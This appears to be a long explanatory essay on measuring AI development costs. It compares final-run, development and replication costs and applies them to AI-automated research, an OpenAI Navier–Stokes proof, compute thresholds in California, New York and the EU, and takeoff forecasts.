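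Because r depends on 1 − d, the same increase in the share raises the ratio more when the share is already high. An increase from 50% to 60% raises the ratio from 2 to 2.5, while an increase from 80% to 90% doubles it from 5 to 10.

The effect on growth also depends on how quickly the ratio of total cost to final-run cost changes. Suppose final-run costs double every year for two years while the ratio rises from 2 to 5.6. Final-run costs grow fourfold, but total costs grow about elevenfold, or 3.3-fold a year. If the same rise took ten years, with final-run costs still doubling every year, total costs would grow about 2.2-fold a year, only about 11% more than if the ratio had stayed constant.

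A rising ratio of total development cost to final-run cost can also make efficiency gains look larger than they are. If the final-run cost of reaching some level of ability fell fourfold while the ratio rose from 2 to 5.6, the total cost would fall only 1.4-fold. This would make progress look sudden only if the ratio changed abruptly.

A falling ratio of total cost to final-run cost has the opposite effect. If developers needed fewer experiments, total costs would fall faster than final-run costs, and final-run figures would understate their progress.

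### If AI does the research

The best reply to this argument is that past projects took years because people did the research. If AI takes over that work, the development period may shrink too.

Yudkowsky made the argument with computer chips. For decades, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every year and a half. He imagined minds that think a million times faster than people and do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. It would be strange to expect them to need a year and a half for the next doubling, because that period reflects how fast human engineers work. DeepMind's three years of work on Go likewise reflect how fast human researchers work.

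Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* describes how AI systems that could do all the work of AI research, from choosing questions to running experiments, might quickly build better systems, which would then build even better ones.

How much AI can shorten a project depends on what took up the time. Suppose people spent 24 of the invented project's 36 months thinking, writing code and interpreting results, and the other 12 waiting for experiments to finish. If AI did the human part ten times faster, the project would still take 14.4 months. Even if that part took no time, the project would take 12 months. Going below that would require fewer or smaller experiments, or more computing power. AI researchers might well find ways to use fewer experiments, so 12 months is not a firm limit.

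Christiano accepted that AI would speed up research but expected people to see it happening, because earlier systems would make AI research somewhat faster before any system could transform it. He described AI doubling the speed of research, doubling it again six months later and again three months after that. If the intervals kept halving, all the later doublings would come within a year of the first. Even on this gradual view, past project times would soon be a poor guide, and the disagreement is about how much warning there would be.

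Yudkowsky guessed that AI that was mediocre at improving itself might come only a month, or even an hour, before AI that was great at it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* found this less convincing than Christiano's picture, noting that junior researchers already do much of a lab's work but still need a brilliant professor for some problems. AI Impacts thought that this kind of feedback rarely becomes fast enough to dominate everything else, but said that good quantitative models could change its view.

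This reply makes it more important to record project time. If the gap between one system and the next fell from eight months to four and then to two, a graph of project months would show research speeding up. A graph of hours since the last run began would not show this, because each run could still take 100 hours.

### The 88 hours before the Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The agents proved that, in these equations, a smooth force acting on a fluid at rest can make its speed become infinite within a finite time.

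According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first agent started work. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

The 88 hours measure how long a trained model took to solve a problem, not how long it took to train, but people can mistake them for the whole effort in the same way. At the start of those hours, OpenAI set agents to work on all the open prize problems, including Navier–Stokes, and some easier ones. After about 50 hours, a group of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. If the Euler group started at the same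 time as the other agents, the concentrated effort on Navier–Stokes lasted about 38 hours.

The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion on all the problems together. Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at $6.5 million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI's executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". Counting every problem OpenAI tried would multiply the number of tokens by 2.3.

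None of these sums appears to include the cost of creating the model. OpenAI had been training it since 28 August, four days before the agents started, and switched them to a further-trained version during the work. OpenAI did not give the cost of that training or of the research behind it. Only part of those costs would count towards this proof, as with any shared base model.

The mathematics had a much longer history:

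| Starting point | Time until the proof on 5 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI launches the agents, 1 September 2026 | 88 hours |
| OpenAI starts training the model, 28 August 2026 | 8 days |
| Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa prove a related result, 2023 | About 3 years |
| Martínez-Zoroa introduces the approach in a thesis, 2021 | About 5 years |
| Hou and Luo find infinite speeds in a related problem, 2013 | About 13 years |
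| Leray proves that solutions exist in a generalised sense, 1934 | About 92 years |

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains why the work of Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba mattered most. They combined an infinite series of well-behaved flows into one that reached infinite speed. But their method needed an irregular outside force and the prize problem required a smooth one, so the remaining step was to overcome that obstacle.

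Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were also working on it. They had spent about a year on related problems with help from several AI models, and by 22 August they had a computer-checked proof for the Euler equations with an outside force. OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems. The rumour was false, but it gave OpenAI reason to think a solution was within reach.

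Buckmaster and OpenAI dispute whether the company benefited in other ways. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied this and said that its model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means. But Scientific American reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work, though it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

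The 88 hours are therefore a poor measure of how long it took to solve the problem. They are still remarkable, because the agents closed a gap that had remained open for three years after Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work in 2023.

The case also supports the argument that AI can shorten research itself. DeepMind's researchers worked out how to train AlphaGo Zero before its final run began, whereas OpenAI's agents did much of their research during the 88 hours. Groups of agents tried different approaches, and OpenAI used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas and pass them between groups. People still chose the problems and decided where to concentrate the effort.

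Mathematics may be unusually easy to speed up in this way. A proof requires no physical experiments, and a computer can check it in hours. But researchers usually have to train a model with a new training method to find out whether it works.

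## Which cost figure answers which question?

Final-run cost is the right figure for comparing training methods and following trends over many years. Development cost is better for judging who can build a leading model and whether the model earns back what its developer spent. Replication cost best indicates how soon others will have a similar model. California and New York decide which models to regulate based roughly on the computing used in the final run, while the EU also counts some related computing outside that run.

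### Comparing two training methods

The FLOP count of the final run is the most direct measure for comparing how much work two training methods need to reach the same level of ability. Dollar cost also depends on chip prices, and development cost depends on how many unsuccessful approaches a team happened to try. Counting operations showed that DeepSeek-V3 was cheaper than Llama 3.1 405B because it needed less arithmetic.

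Methods that are hard to set up are an exception. Suppose method X costs $2 million a run after $6 million of hyperparameter search, while method Y costs $3 million a run after $1 million of search. If a developer can reuse the settings, training n models costs, in millions of dollars:

X = 6 + 2n

Y = 1 + 3n

X has the cheaper final run, but Y costs less in total for anyone training fewer than five models. A fair comparison would give both the search cost and the final-run cost.

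### Entering, copying and earning the money back

A company that wants to build something new must pay for experiments and staff before the final run, so its budget must cover the development cost. If it can't rent enough chips, it must also buy them. For GPT-4, the chips cost about 20 times the amortised cost of the final run. Staying at the frontier costs even more, because the company must repeat the effort for each new model. The best guide to that cost is a leading company's yearly R&D spending, which for OpenAI in 2024 was about ten times the cost of its final runs.

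Matching an existing model is cheaper, and the relevant figure is replication cost. If that cost is C today, a follower has a budget of B, and costs fall by a factor of g each year, the wait is:

years = ln(C ÷ B) ÷ ln(g)

Suppose a leader spent $1 billion on development, including $100 million on the final run, and a follower could now repeat the result for $200 million. The follower has $20 million, and costs fall fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed. With $200 million as C, the formula gives a wait of 20 months. The final-run cost would give 14 months, and the total development cost would give 34. All three are probably too short, since the formula treats salaries as if they fell as fast as the price of computing.

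The cost to weigh against a model's expected earnings depends on how much the developer has already spent. Suppose a final run costs $10 million and the rest of the project costs $46 million, which is Olmo 3's ratio, and the developer expects to earn $30 million from the model after paying to serve customers. The developer should not start the project, because it would cost $56 million in total. But if it learns how little the model will earn only after spending the $46 million, it should still go ahead with the final run, because spending another $10 million brings in $30 million and reduces its loss from $46 million to $26 million.

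In retrospect, a model's earnings should be compared with its development cost. Some of the experiments included in that cost will also help later models, which again raises the problem of dividing shared costs. An investor can avoid this problem by comparing a company's total R&D spending with its total earnings from all its models.

### The case for final-run cost

The strongest argument for final-run cost is that outsiders can check it. If a developer publishes its GPU-hours, parameters and training tokens, anyone can calculate the implied GPU utilisation (35% for DeepSeek-V3) and judge whether it is plausible. Outsiders can't check spending on experiments this way. A developer could claim to have spent ten times as much on ablations, or nothing, and no one could disprove it by examining the finished model.

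Final-run cost figures exist for far more systems than total development figures do. Epoch AI's 2023 cost analysis covered 124 systems, whereas Denain and Wu could estimate the final-run share for only three companies. They want to add more but lack reliable data on what companies spend on computing, and their best source so far has been stock-market filings.

The boundaries of development cost are also more disputed than those of final-run cost. Analysts disagree about whether the final run includes post-training, but anyone estimating development cost must also decide how to count unreleased models, basic research and staff who work on several projects. For tracking growth over many years, a consistent narrow measure is more useful than a broad one whose scope keeps changing, as long as the ratio between them is fairly stable.

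Final-run cost is a poor basis for comparing projects whose ratios of total to final-run cost differ. A $10 million final run would imply $16 million of computing at SmolLM3's ratio and more than $250 million at Moshi's. A sensible compromise is to report the measured cost of the final run and give a range for the rest. Company accounts suggest ratios of about 4 to 10, so a commercial developer that spends $100 million on a final run probably spends $400 million to $1 billion on R&D computing.

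### How California and New York draw the line

Lawmakers use training computation to decide which models need extra oversight. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, according to AGORA's archive copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The definition does not mention experiments, failed runs or synthetic data.

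New York reached the same rule after changing its mind twice. The RAISE Act, as first introduced in the State Assembly, defined compute cost as the cost of computing used in "training a model", which left unclear whether experiments counted. It would also have required large developers to report their total compute cost to the attorney general every year. The later version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), narrowed the definition to "the final training run", priced at average published cloud rates. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and had a compute cost above $100 million, as well as models distilled from them at a compute cost above $5 million.

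The governor signed that version in December 2025 and an amendment replacing it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment removed both the dollar threshold and the rule on distilled models. The new text, published by the New York State Senate, uses the same wording as California's law for counting computing. Both states still use dollars to identify large developers, but the test is now yearly revenue above $500 million.

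Dropping the price of the run from the legal threshold prevents models from escaping regulation just because computing gets cheaper. At V3's rate of 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour and $2 an hour, 10^26 operations would cost about $167 million. If performance per dollar keeps improving at the pace Cottier and colleagues measured, the same run would fall below $100 million in about a year and a half. The signed version of the RAISE Act would then no longer have covered the resulting model, even though it would be just as capable. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had the same weakness, since a California State Assembly analysis describes the same combination of 10^26 operations and $100 million.

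Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue for keeping both a cost threshold and a compute threshold and letting either one trigger the rules. Paying people to write training data costs money but uses no computing, while generating data with a model uses a lot of computing and may cost little. A developer facing only one threshold could stay under it by switching from one method to the other. Under their proposal, a run above 10^26 operations would also still count if falling prices brought its cost below the cost threshold.

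### What the EU counts

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission (2025) published guidelines on what compute to count toward this threshold. Its web page about them, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, says the guidelines are not binding but guide enforcement, which has been able to include fines since August 2026.

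Under the guidelines, developers should include all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities, but they may leave out computing that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research. For example, they can leave out a trial run that teaches the team which learning rate to use, but should include the computing used to produce private training data.

The table applies this rule to an invented project. The American column refers to California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act.

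| Activity | Computing, in 10^24 FLOP | Counted in the EU? | Counted in California and New York? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the base model | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 2.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | 2.5 | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Ablations and hyperparameter search | 5.0 | No | Not mentioned |
| An abandoned training run | 2.0 | Probably not | Not mentioned |
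| Training a reward model | 0.3 | No | Not mentioned |
| Evaluating the model | 0.2 | No | Not mentioned |
| Training the teacher model | 20.0 | No | Not mentioned |

The EU total is 10.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just above the threshold. The project itself used 18.0 × 10^24, and adding the teacher's compute would bring the total to 38.0 × 10^24. If California and New York count only the listed items, the total is 8.0 × 10^24, far below their threshold, which is much higher than the EU's.

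Whether the model exceeds the threshold depends on how the synthetic data is counted. Suppose the developer discarded 80% of the data it generated. The guidelines still count all of it, because the developer had to generate the poor examples to find the good ones. Counting only the examples it kept would lower the total to 8.5 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

The guidelines do not give a general rule for failed training runs. A failed run probably does not count if the team discarded its parameters, because it contributed only lessons. But if the team started the successful run from a saved version of the failed one, the computing used to produce those parameters would count, because the guidelines include existing parameters that a developer builds into a new model.

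This narrow treatment of experiments makes sense for a law about risk, because two identical models are equally dangerous even if one developer succeeded at once and the other failed ten times. Under the guidelines, the developer of a distilled model counts the computing used to generate the teacher model's answers, unless those answers are public, but not the computing used to train the teacher. Leaving out the teacher's training is harder to justify, since the distilled model gets some of its abilities from it.

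Casper and colleagues call this kind of omission the distillation loophole. They were responding to a draft of the guidelines that, by their account, included teacher models, but the Commission left teacher models out of the final text. Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, whose $5.6 million cost figure excludes R1. DeepSeek later disclosed the cost of R1's own training, which was only about 5% of V3's figure. This weakens the example, although the disclosed cost may not cover the earlier version of R1 that V3 learned from. The loophole would matter far more for a small model with a very large teacher, like the one in the table.

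Developers could also exploit the exemption for public data. If the invented company published its synthetic dataset, it would no longer have to count the 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP used to produce it, and the total for the same model would drop to 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Casper and colleagues also want to exempt open resources, but they suggest still counting anything the same developer released shortly before the project, for example in the previous six months.

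Small differences in counting can matter for real models too. By the 6-FLOP approximation, pre-training DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below the EU threshold. For V3.2, post-training cost more than 10% as much as pre-training. The same share would bring V4-Pro to about 10.7 × 10^24 FLOP, above the threshold. Whether the threshold applies therefore depends on counting post-training, which some older cost figures left out.

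The guidelines allow an error of 30% of the reported estimate, which is larger than the gap in this case. Both of the Commission's GPU-hour examples assume 50% utilisation. A developer that used that figure for a run with V3's 35% utilisation would overestimate its compute by exactly the permitted margin.

A separate rule covers companies that modify someone else's model. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that they take on a model provider's obligations only if they use more than a third of the resources that went into training the original. s1's 7 GPU-hours would be far below that limit. Cursor's Composer 2 would be well above it, because Cursor apparently used about three times as much computing as Moonshot used to train the base model. The rule avoids counting the base model's training as part of every small modification, but still covers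 a company that did most of the training itself.

### Pricing a run that has not happened yet

Forecasters also use final-run cost to estimate when someone will be able to afford a future system. The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It estimates when developers could train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

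Cotra first estimated how much computing the training would take with the methods of 2020, using comparisons with biology. One was the computing a human brain does while growing up, about 10^24 FLOP. Another was all the computing done by nervous systems during evolution, about 10^41 FLOP. Cotra gave most weight to estimates in between, based on neural networks of roughly the brain's size.

Three trends then make the run affordable. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years and that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on the largest run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of American GDP. The median forecast was around 2050.

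This calculation accounts for research mainly by assuming that algorithms keep improving. Its budget is for a single training run and leaves out the cost of the experiments behind that improvement. So the omission matters only if the assumed budget actually has to cover the whole project.

The choice of cost figure has a surprisingly small effect on the forecast date. If the computing needed halves every two and a half years, the three trends together narrow the gap between cost and budget by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Multiplying the cost by Olmo 3's 5.6 would then delay the forecast by about 1.9 years, and multiplying it by 10 would delay it by 2.6. Once spending reaches its limit and grows only with the economy, the delays rise to about three and four years respectively. The choice of biological comparison matters much more, because the comparisons differ by a factor of 10^17.

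The choice of cost figure matters more for whether the spending is believable. One percent of American GDP is now about $300 billion. If final runs remained 10% to 18% of all computing for research and development, a developer that spent this much on one run would need to spend $1.7 trillion to $3 trillion on that computing in total, or 5.6% to 10% of GDP. Cotra's limit is plausible only if the economy can support that, several companies or governments share the cost, or experiments grow more slowly than final runs.

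The choice of cost figure also matters when people check Cotra's forecast against events. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's final training run cost $490 million, about half the $1 billion Cotra assumed for the largest run in 2025. But OpenAI alone was on course to spend about $9 billion on R&D computing that year. Grok 4's run therefore cost less than forecast, even though developers had much more money for AI research than a $1 billion run would suggest.

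In Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff speeds, which builds on Cotra's work, algorithmic progress depends on how much developers invest in research. This is a more realistic way to include development, but it requires estimating how much progress each extra dollar of research produces.

### When training computation stops tracking ability

Laws and forecasts that rely on final-run computing are based on the assumption that it indicates something about what a model can do. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, gave reasons to doubt this. He wrote that progress in algorithms has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He also wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations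 to train.

If Kaplan's figure covers the same computing that California and New York count, those models are not "frontier models" under either state's law. A fixed threshold will miss more and more capable systems as training becomes more efficient. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered and whether developers can tell before training begins. Both criteria favour counting the final run, even if the threshold has to change.

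Kaplan also wrote in the post that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. This weakens the case that final-run cost is easy to check, because outsiders often have to guess when a developer does not publish its inputs.

In the same post, Kaplan nevertheless called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. That is consistent with small final runs, since developers also use computing for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. A company's total R&D computing may therefore be a better guide to what it can build next than the size of its latest training run.

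### What a cost report should disclose

Casper and colleagues propose that developers list each activity with its purpose, computing and cost, and justify anything they estimate or leave out. They accept that this would be a burden and could expose sensitive information. But much of it already appears in public reports. DeepSeek gave GPU-hours and an hourly price for V3, and the Allen Institute separated Olmo 3's experiments from its final runs. A usable report would include:

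- the final run's GPU-hours, chip type and dates for each stage, along with the parameters used per token and the number of training tokens
- the price per GPU-hour, and whether it is a rental price or an amortised cost
- the computing used for experiments, failed runs and data generation, on separate lines
- any existing models that the project built on or learned from, and who made them
- spending on staff and human-written data, or a note that the total leaves it out
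- when the project began and how many chips it had
- the margin of error for anything the developer estimated
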